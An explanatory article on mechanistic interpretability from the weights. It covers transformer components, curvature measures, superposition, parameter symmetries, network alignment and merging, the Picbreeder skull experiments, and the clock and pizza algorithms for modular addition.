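# Interpreting neural networks through the geometry of their parameters

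## What does it mean to look for meaning in a network's weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. It turns an input, such as a sentence in numerical form, into an output, such as a probability for every word that might come next. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many steps until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained network can be very good at its task even though no one has written down how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how such networks work. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling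 it.

Most research on interpreting neural networks studies activations, the numbers a network computes while processing one input. A smaller line of work studies the weights, which are the same for every input. All of the weights can be examined, whereas activations exist only for inputs that someone has run. The weights also carry out the computation, together with the network's fixed nonlinear operations, and Sharkey and colleagues consider their neglect a general problem in the field. But a single weight means nothing on its own. A weight of 0.7 from one unit to another is uninformative until someone knows what both units represent. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) names this need for context as a core challenge of interpreting weights, a task it compares to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

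### Networks, weights and activations

A small network takes an input vector x, multiplies it by a matrix W₁, applies a simple nonlinear function g to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

f(x) = W₂ g(W₁x)

A common choice for g is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Without g, the two matrices would reduce to the single matrix W₂W₁, and the extra layer would add nothing. The outputs of g are the activations of the network's neurons. Each row of W₁ is the direction in input space that one neuron is said to "read". The neuron's activation depends on the dot product of the input with that row, so it is large when the input points strongly in that direction. Each column of W₂ is the direction that a neuron is said to "write", meaning that the neuron adds it to the output in proportion to its activation.

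Deeper networks follow the same pattern. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a network with five inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each and three outputs. Its matrices hold 48 weights, and it also has 11 biases (constants that shift a layer's results up or down), for a total of 59 parameters. Putting these numbers in one column gives the parameter vector. Parameter space has one axis per entry, so the trained network is one point in a space with 59 axes. A large language model is also one point in its parameter space, which has billions of axes.

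### The parts of a transformer

Most language models today are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a vector for each. As a vector passes through the layers, each layer adds its output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

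Attention layers move information between tokens. Each consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head has four matrices: query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. For every position j up to and including i, the head computes

score(i, j) = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) / √d

where d is the head's own dimension, often 64 or 128. A function named softmax turns the scores into positive proportions aᵢⱼ that sum to one, and the head adds to position i the vector

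Σⱼ aᵢⱼ OVxⱼ

An attention head's query, key, value and output matrices act only as two products, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The query-key product QᵀK determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value product OV determines what information it moves from them.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. They have the form of the small network above, typically with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as adding new concepts to the stream. At the end of the network, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

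Each layer adds its output to its input, so a later layer receives an earlier layer's output directly as well as through the layers between them. Multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix gives the strength of that direct connection. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of the product virtual weights. They are not stored in the model, but they are often easier to interpret than the weights that are.

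### Loss and curvature

The loss measures a network's error on its data. For language models it is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Near the end of successful training the slopes are close to zero, and most of the remaining local information is in the curvature, which is how fast the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

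Even in a network with two weights, the loss can rise much faster in one direction than in another. Let the network be f(x) = abx, with a single training example whose input and target are both 1, and let the loss be ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 1, the loss and its gradient are both zero. Raising both weights by 0.1 makes the product ab 1.21 and the loss about 0.022. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 makes the product 0.99 and the loss 0.00005. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, describes this difference. Its diagonal entries are b² and a², and its off-diagonal entries are both 2ab − 1, so all four equal 1 at this point. The curvature is therefore 2 along the direction in which both weights rise equally and 0 along the direction in which one rises as much as the other falls.

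At a = b = 0, the same formula gives a negative curvature along the first of these directions, so the loss falls as the two weights grow together. Negative curvature is a problem for any method that treats curvature as a kind of distance, and the full Hessian is far too large for a real network (a billion weights would need a billion billion entries). *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training examples, gives these two reasons for replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. This matrix is based on treating the network's output as a linear function of its weights near the current point, and its curvature is never negative. For the cross-entropy loss, it equals the Fisher information matrix.

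The Fisher information starts from a different question: how much do the network's predictions change when the weights move? The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, under one probability distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between that distribution's probabilities and another's, and it is zero only when the two agree. For a small change Δ in the weights, Dangel and colleagues show, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

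½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Suppose a network answers "yes" with probability σ(ax₁ + bx₂), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and suppose a = b = 0, so that every answer is a coin toss. Let x₁ equal 1 on every input, and let x₂ equal 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest. The Fisher entry for a is 0.25 and the entry for b is 0.0025. Raising a by 0.2 changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about 0.005, and raising b by 0.2 changes them by a hundredth of that.

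That calculation doesn't use the correct labels, because the Fisher information averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. (The empirical Fisher, a common shortcut, uses the recorded labels and is a different matrix.) The result does depend on how often each input occurs. On the rare inputs where x₂ is 1, b has exactly as much influence as a, but the curvature, averaged over all inputs, makes b look a hundred times less important.

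### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the activation vector extends further along that direction when the feature is stronger. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers still lack a satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that some models represent some concepts in other ways.

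Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with strength 1, a neuron that reads the second direction receives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so the overlap does no harm. When the first two are both active with strength 1, each of their neurons receives 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works only if features are rarely active at the same time. Because of superposition, individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation.

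Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover the overlapping directions. An SAE is a separate two-layer network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, only a few of them nonzero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Each position in the list has its own direction, and researchers hope that training makes these directions coincide with features. The rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million entries into GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

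A transcoder is built like an SAE but trained on a different target. It takes the input to a layer of the network, usually an MLP layer, and learns to produce that layer's output, again using a few active entries from a long list. It can therefore stand in for the layer, and each entry links a direction it reads to a direction it writes. While an SAE describes the network's state at one place, a transcoder offers a simpler account of one step of the computation, but its weights are newly trained and the original layer may work differently.

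A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes a circuit from a component, such as a head or a neuron, which is only a place where computation happens. It also treats claims about circuits as causal claims. The basic way to check such a claim is ablation, which means removing or shrinking part of the network and seeing what changes in the output.

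### Three senses of "parameter geometry"

Researchers use the phrase for different things, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the others.

One can look for meaning in the directions and angles within a single network's weights. This involves asking which directions a matrix reads and writes, and whether the directions one layer writes line up with those a later layer reads. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some MLP neurons write a direction nearly opposite to the one they read, and suggested that these neurons may delete information from the residual stream. Such angles can be computed from the weights alone. Parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into simple parts, works with the same kind of directions but uses data to choose among them.

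The geometry of a network's parameters can also mean the shape of the loss around the trained weights. The Hessian, the Fisher information and the local learning coefficient all describe that shape. The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of nearby weights with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. All three depend on both the data and the network, so the same weights can have a different geometry on French text than on computer code.

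Lastly, it can refer to the positions of different networks relative to one another. The simplest case compares a model before and after further training, and represents the difference between them as an arrow. Other work uses large collections of networks. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that treats trained networks as data, and trains further models to predict a network's performance from its weights or to generate new weights. Distances between networks need careful interpretation, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, the two-weight network above gives identical outputs at (1, 1) and at (2, ½).

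### Tests for an explanation

Interpretability research has produced convincing explanations that turned out to be false, as well as rival explanations of the same thing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that cannot both be right. They argue that a valid explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and make predictions that could fail. For explanations drawn from weights, these requirements and some related evidence can be reduced to four tests.

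An explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs, because fitting the examples that suggested it is easy. Sharkey and colleagues recount an experiment in which people looked at the inputs that most strongly activated a direction in BERT, an early language model, and described what the direction stood for. Their descriptions differed greatly depending on which collection of text the inputs came from.

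An explanation should also correctly predict what happens when the weights are changed. If a certain part of the weights performs a certain job, removing that part should damage the job and leave unrelated abilities mostly intact. Matching outputs is weaker evidence, since different computations can give the same answers. For example, a small transformer learned to do modular addition (clock arithmetic) using Fourier transforms, but a list of correct sums would fit equally well with the adding and carrying a person might do. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask that an explanation predict the activations at each layer, and that those activations play their supposed role under intervention. An explanation's mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which it matches the computation itself. Interventions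 can also mislead, because a damaged network may behave in ways the intact one never does.

The complete list of weights passes both of these tests perfectly, but it explains nothing, because an explanation has to be short enough to understand. Elhage and colleagues met this problem in the simplest transformers, which have one attention layer and no MLP layers. They could rewrite each head's weights as a table of effects of tokens on tokens, and these tables fully described the algorithm. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has 2.5 billion entries. Researchers have not settled how short an explanation must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list several measures, including the number of entities an explanation posits and its length in bits, and these can give different rankings of the same explanations.

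An explanation should describe the network itself and not only its training data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed how easily a method can fail to do this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then described what a sample of the SAE entries each responded to, and they scored how well the descriptions picked out the right tokens. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons and do not decide between them. The text may already have a sparse, overlapping structure that random networks preserve, or random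 networks may amplify such structure or even introduce it. The standard scores did not reflect a real difference between the models, which was that entries became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of the trained models but not in those of the random copies.

A pattern in trained weights is evidence of learning only if comparable random weights lack it. Any matrix, including a random one, has some directions that it stretches most and some pairs of columns at unusually small angles.

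## If many sets of weights compute the same function, what can their geometry show?

A network's weights determine its function, but many different sets of weights can compute the same function. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same on every input, and all common architectures have many of these symmetries. Something that looks meaningful in a trained network may therefore only reflect which of the equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach.

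### Symmetries that hold for any weights

The simplest symmetry is reordering. In the small network f(x) = W₂g(W₁x), two hidden neurons can trade places if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. For a permutation matrix P (an identity matrix with its rows rearranged), the transformation is

W₁ → PW₁,  W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

The function g acts on each number separately, so g(PW₁x) = Pg(W₁x), and Pᵀ then undoes P. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings. Each MLP layer of the smallest GPT-2 model has 3,072 neurons (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026, *Interfaces and Modules*), which gives about 10^9381 orderings per layer, and the model has 12 such layers. Whole attention heads can also swap positions within their layer.

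ReLU neurons have a second symmetry, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Anyone can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. For a whole layer, with D a diagonal matrix of positive numbers,

W₁ → DW₁,  W₂ → W₂D⁻¹

Unlike reordering, this symmetry is continuous, so each neuron contributes a curve of equivalent weights. GELU and SiLU, smoother alternatives to ReLU that are common in language models, lack this symmetry.

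Attention heads have much more freedom, since their four matrices act only through the products QᵀK and OV. For any invertible d × d matrix G, the change

Q → (G⁻¹)ᵀQ,  K → GK

leaves the product QᵀK as it was, because G⁻¹G cancels in the middle. In the same way, V → HV and O → OH⁻¹ leave OV alone for any invertible H. When d is 64, G and H have 4,096 free entries each, so a single head can move in 8,192 independent directions with no effect on the model. Some models also add a constant vector (a bias) to every key. Changing it shifts all the scores at a given position by the same amount, and softmax ignores such a shift, so this vector has no influence at all.

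Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which restricts the query-key symmetry. It groups the head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score between positions i and j then depends on QᵀR(j − i)K, where R(j − i) is the rotation for the distance between them. A change of basis G preserves the scores only if G⁻¹RG = R at every distance. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that the matrices satisfying this condition are those that rotate and scale each pair separately. With one angle and one scale per pair, the query-key symmetry of a head of width 64 has 64 dimensions instead of 4,096. Rotary encoding applies no rotation between the value and output matrices, so their symmetry is unchanged. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that these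 two kinds of basis change, together with exchanges of heads, account for the whole symmetry of attention with rotary encoding. *GaugeQuant* (2026) adds that query heads sharing one set of keys and values must also share the change of basis on the value side.

The residual stream can also have a symmetry. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the fact that in a model with RMSNorm, a common step that rescales a vector according to its length, rotating the entire stream leaves the model's function unchanged if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. In such a model, the seventeenth coordinate of the stream has no special meaning, but the angle between two directions stays the same under any rotation.

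### Symmetries that hold only at particular weights

Kozyra and Bronstein call a second group of equivalences accidental, because they depend on the values of the weights. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the neuron ReLU(x − 5) is never active, so its outgoing weights can take any value. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Outgoing weights of 3 and 1 have the same effect as 2 and 2, or 100 and −96. Someone who saw the weights 100 and −96 would see two strong neurons opposing each other, although their combined effect is only 4.

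With a complete list of symmetries, researchers could determine exactly when two sets of weights compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys what mathematicians have proved about this. For tanh networks, reordering neurons and flipping signs are the only symmetries under certain known conditions. ReLU networks are harder to analyze because they can have hidden symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. In experiments the survey reports, networks without hidden symmetries were more common when layers were wider and less common when networks were deeper.

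Even the number of free directions can differ between weights that compute the same function. The network f(x) = abx outputs zero for every x both at a = 0, b = 1 and at a = b = 0. At the first point, a small change in a changes the output, but at the second, changing either weight alone leaves the output at zero.

### The objection to flatness

A symmetry can change the curvature of the loss without changing the function the network computes. The loss from the earlier two-weight example, now written L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², has a Hessian whose trace (the sum of the diagonal entries, a common measure of overall sharpness) is w₁² + w₂². If both weights start at 1, multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the function f(x) = w₁w₂x unchanged but raises the trace from 2 to 100.01.

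| Measurement | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Function computed | f(x) = x | f(x) = x |
| Trace of the Hessian | 2 | 100.01 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Loss after raising w₂ by 10% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Directions with zero curvature | 1 | 1 |

Repeating the step makes the trace arbitrarily large. Researchers had proposed that networks at flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction, do better on new data. Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling can make a minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp without changing any of its predictions. Sharpness alone therefore cannot explain how well the network generalises. The same objection applies to interpretability claims, such as the claim that one layer matters more than another because the loss is steeper in its weights. Using GELU instead of ReLU doesn't remove the problem,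 because multiplying an attention head's Q by 10 and its K by 0.1 still leaves its attention scores unchanged.

Training favours some equivalent weights over others, however. Many training runs use weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. In this example that sum equals the trace, so weight decay favours (1, 1), the flattest solution with positive weights. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes balanced norms as the symmetric state for rescaling and reports that weight decay makes symmetric states the preferred solutions. Two networks trained with the same recipe may therefore be more comparable than Dinh's argument suggests, but a difference in sharpness between networks trained with different recipes could come from the recipes alone.

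### Quantities that symmetries leave alone

One reply to the objection is to measure only properties that all the equivalent versions share. The last two rows of the table give simple examples. Changing a weight by 10% has the same effect at both points because rescaling the weight also rescales the change. Both points also have the same number of flat directions, although the steepness of the other direction differs. The local learning coefficient stays the same under smooth, invertible changes of the weights, which is one of the main arguments for using it.

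For attention heads, the obvious quantities to study are the products QᵀK and OV. A single row of Q depends on an arbitrary choice of basis, but the product doesn't, and neither does the set of residual-stream directions that Q can read. With rotary encoding, QᵀK describes only the case of two tokens at the same position, and a full description needs the matrix QᵀR(j − i)K for each distance. If the model also permits rotations of the residual stream, the entries of these products still depend on the choice of rotation. Multiplying each side by the token embeddings or unembeddings removes this dependence, because they rotate with the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues computed the resulting tables of token-to-token effects for small transformers.

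These products can be much larger than the matrices they replace. In a model with a 768-dimensional residual stream and heads of width 64, Q and K have 98,304 entries between them, while QᵀK has 589,824. In an MLP layer, no product can replace the two matrices, because a nonlinear function separates them. The directions that each neuron reads and writes are still well defined, up to the order of the neurons and, for ReLU, a positive factor. MLP neurons are therefore a more natural starting point than the coordinates inside a head, even if superposition makes many of the neurons hard to interpret.

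### Aligning networks before comparing them

The other approach is to choose matching versions of two networks and compare those. Averaging the weights of unmatched networks shows why this is necessary. Suppose one network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a second is the same network with its two neurons swapped. The incoming weights are (1, −1) in the first and (−1, 1) in the second. Their average is (0, 0), so averaging two networks that compute |x| exactly gives a network that outputs zero for every input.

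Researchers measure this kind of failure with the loss barrier, which *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) defines as the highest loss on the straight line between two networks minus the average loss at its ends. In 2018, two groups found that curved paths of low loss often connect independently trained networks. Straight paths of low loss are rarer. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), they usually connect networks that shared their early training or that researchers have aligned.

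The first methods for aligning networks reordered their neurons. Han and colleagues trace this idea to Entezari and colleagues (2022), who proposed that the right reordering would put independently trained networks in the same low-loss region, with no barrier between them. Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) developed Git Re-Basin, a set of practical algorithms for finding such reorderings. One way to align two layers is to score each possible pair of neurons, one from each network, by the similarity of their incoming and outgoing weights. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score.

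Permutations cover only a small part of the symmetry of attention heads. In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore aligned heads by rotation. For each pair of heads, they computed the rotation that brings one head's query and key matrices as close as possible to the other's, and did the same for the value and output matrices. Both rotations can be computed exactly, in seconds for a whole model. The method brought two vision transformers closer together than permutation methods did.

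Its effect on merged models was less impressive. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa on different datasets for recognising emotions or names, then averaged the results by three methods, with and without alignment. They write that alignment consistently improved merging, but in 11 of their 18 comparisons it changed the score by 0.03 points or less on a 100-point scale, and one of those changes was a slight fall. Six of the seven larger gains were for DeBERTa, and the largest raised a score from 10.8 to 23.3. The fine-tuned copies of each model had started from the same pretrained weights, so there may have been little rotation to correct. Alignment brought the two vision transformers closer in parameter space, but after merging they reached only 10% to 33% accuracy on a ten-class test, where guessing gives 10%.

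*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* had more success by allowing a wider set of symmetries, including rotations of the residual stream, and by learning the alignment to reduce the loss along the path. For small vision transformers trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the barrier fell to zero. This is good evidence that much of the apparent distance between those networks came from symmetry. But *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports a case in which a barrier remained after alignment. It also proves that in narrow networks the set of perfect solutions can split into separate pieces, and that different training algorithms can end up in different pieces.

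A barrier that remains after alignment is hard to interpret, because the networks may differ in substance or the search may have missed the best alignment. A path without a barrier shows that all the networks along it perform well on the data, but not that they work in the same way. Networks can even share an embedding and still use different algorithms.

### The same picture from different weights

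Networks whose weights differ only by a symmetry work in the same way, but other networks with nearly identical outputs can have different internal organisation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies this with networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on all coordinates produces the whole image. Each neuron's activations across these coordinates also form an image, so every step of the computation can be seen.

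Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks that generated them, adding neurons and connections. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the network that produced it as a standard layered one without changing its computation. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent until it produced a practically identical skull.

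In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the intermediate images are an irregular patchwork, and the two halves match only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time over a range of values and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved network, one weight opened the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight mostly distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. They call the evolved network's organisation a unified factored representation and the trained network's a fractured entangled representation.

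Two parameterizations can compute the same function but differ in which functions a small change in their weights can produce. For example, c(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) and c₁ReLU(x) + c₂ReLU(−x) both compute |x| when all the constants are 1. Changing c alters the slope on both sides at once, so the function stays symmetric, while changing c₁ alters only the right side.

Reordering neurons can't explain the contrast between the skulls, because it moves each weight to another place in its matrix without changing how sweeping that weight alters the picture. Sweeping one weight at a time could still miss a meaningful direction that combines several weights. Kumar and colleagues tested this by re-expressing each layer's activations along their directions of greatest variation, which made the trained network look only slightly more orderly. They also swept weights along random directions, and again only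 the evolved network gave coherent changes. Ordinary ReLU networks trained on the same pictures showed similar disorder.

The experiments show that networks with matching outputs can be organised differently, and that single weights can have clear meanings in some networks. They don't show how common either kind of organisation is. The study covers three pictures (the skull, a butterfly and an apple), and the authors judged the sweeps by eye. They also chose which sweeps to print, though they published the full set. The evolved networks came from many generations in which people selected appealing variations produced by small mutations, so it is unsurprising that changing one weight has an appealing effect.

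In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026), who also co-wrote the earlier study, measured forgetting instead of relying on judgement by eye. They fine-tuned each network on one region of its picture, first towards a variation such as an open mouth and then back to the original, for 30 cycles. They measured how much the network had forgotten by the error in the rest of the picture. The evolved networks forgot less than the trained ones on all four variations that fitted their organisation. When the variation was an X painted on one side of the skull, every network forgot a great deal.

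The targets had come from sweeping one weight in the evolved networks, so those networks might have succeeded just by moving that weight. But Lehman and Stanley found that it was not among the weights that moved most in the open-mouth task, and the evolved networks kept their advantage on two targets made with an image-editing model. They also added spare neurons to the evolved networks, with outgoing weights so close to zero that the pictures did not change. Forgetting rose with the number of spare neurons on every task, as fine-tuning had more ways to alter one region of the picture without preserving the rest.

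Extending these results from small networks to language models relies on analogy. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that it used separate mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 did not make the mistake. It may have learned a single mechanism for addition, or it may still have several and have seen enough examples to cover the gaps. We can't tell which from its answers alone.

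## In which networks can the weights be read directly?

In a few networks, researchers have matched the weights to an algorithm or a known set of features closely enough to predict when the network will fail. The best-known example is a small transformer that does clock arithmetic.

### Addition on a circle

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this kind of addition with 113 numbers instead of 12. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network first memorised those pairs, and got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers have also studied this delay with the local learning coefficient.

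The embedding matrix holds a 128-entry vector for each of the 113 numbers. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves, across the numbers 0 to 112. Nearly all of the matrix consisted of waves at six frequencies, and the rest of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The cosine and sine at a frequency k place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113. The strength of each frequency is a length taken over all 128 coordinates, so rotating the residual stream would not change it.

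Once numbers are angles, adding them is a rotation. If a and b sit at the angles α and β, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and 3 is at 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, the position of 1, so the calculation adds 10 and 3 correctly on the clock without a separate step to subtract 12.

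The network then scores each candidate answer c, at angle γ, by

cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

The values cos γ and sin γ are the same for every input, so the output weights can store them. In the example, the correct answer, 1, scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 both score 0.866. With 113 numbers on the circle, the gap between the correct answer and its neighbours would be only 0.0015. Using several frequencies widens this gap. On a second circle, where each hour is a step of 150 degrees, the answer 1 scores 1 again, while 0 and 2 score −0.866. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other.

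Some of the evidence that the network works this way comes from the weights alone. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by the MLP output matrix gives each neuron's direct effect on each answer. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt this product from ten patterns, the cosine and sine at each of the five frequencies, with an error below 0.55% of its size. These are the cos γ and sin γ that the last step uses.

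Interventions also supported the explanation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The middle of the network was harder to read. To find out what the ReLU neurons do, Nanda and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation on every input pair, which was feasible because there are only 12,769 pairs. They then fitted formulas to the activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

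### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can both place numbers on circles and still appear to add them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and another with attention fixed to weight every position equally. Both placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues argued that only the first used the method above, which they called the clock.

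They called the other method the pizza. It starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

½(cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β) = cos((α − β)/2) · (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so finding the answer means finding which slice of the disc the midpoint is in. The midpoint's direction gives only half of the required angle, and it points the opposite way when the factor in front is negative. Absolute values fix both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The score for answer c is then

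|cos((α − β)/2)| cos(α + β − γ)

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The clock method gives the right answer a score of 1 both times, and the pizza method gives it 0.97 and 0.26. For two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is the centre itself, so a single pizza can't tell 1 + 7 from 2 + 8.

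When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. They also devised a measure called distance irrelevance, which is low when the correct answer's score depends mainly on the distance between the inputs. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

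Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons, grouped by frequency. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance, and the points filled the same disc. Their explanation is that each neuron receives

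cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ)

where φ is a phase that belongs to the neuron and is the same for both numbers. They prove that neurons of this kind produce the pizza's disc. If each neuron has two independent phases, one per number, the result is a torus (the surface of a ring). Neither case gives the clock's circle. In hundreds of trained networks, the phases were nearly equal in both kinds of transformer. They were independent in a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

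*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports a similar regularity on the output side of two-layer networks, where each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. These two facts are enough to derive the pizza formula. The neuron's input equals 2 cos((α − β)/2) cos((α + β)/2 + φ). A ReLU distorts this wave, which adds overtones, including one at double the frequency, cos(α + β + 2φ). The neuron adds its activation to the score of answer c with weight cos(γ + 2φ). Over many neurons with evenly spread phases, all the other terms cancel, leaving a multiple of |cos((α − β)/2)| cos(α + β − γ).

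*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses the old distinction. It measures distance irrelevance in networks that add modulo 31 and finds values between 0.976 and 0.990, far on the clock side. These values do not prove that the networks multiply as the clock does. The distance factor differs between frequencies, but if a network used all 15 frequencies equally, the factors would add up to the same total for every pair of distinct numbers. Its scores would then look like a clock's even if each frequency worked like a pizza.

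Whether two networks use the same algorithm also depends on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the clock and the pizza as the same at an abstract level. Both are approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. In the networks, each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and together the frequencies leave one. The evidence on the neurons' inputs suggests that the clock and the pizza are also much more alike in detail than Zhong and colleagues thought. Either way, the circles in the embedding were not enough to show whether the algorithms were the same, and researchers had to examine how the neurons used those circles.

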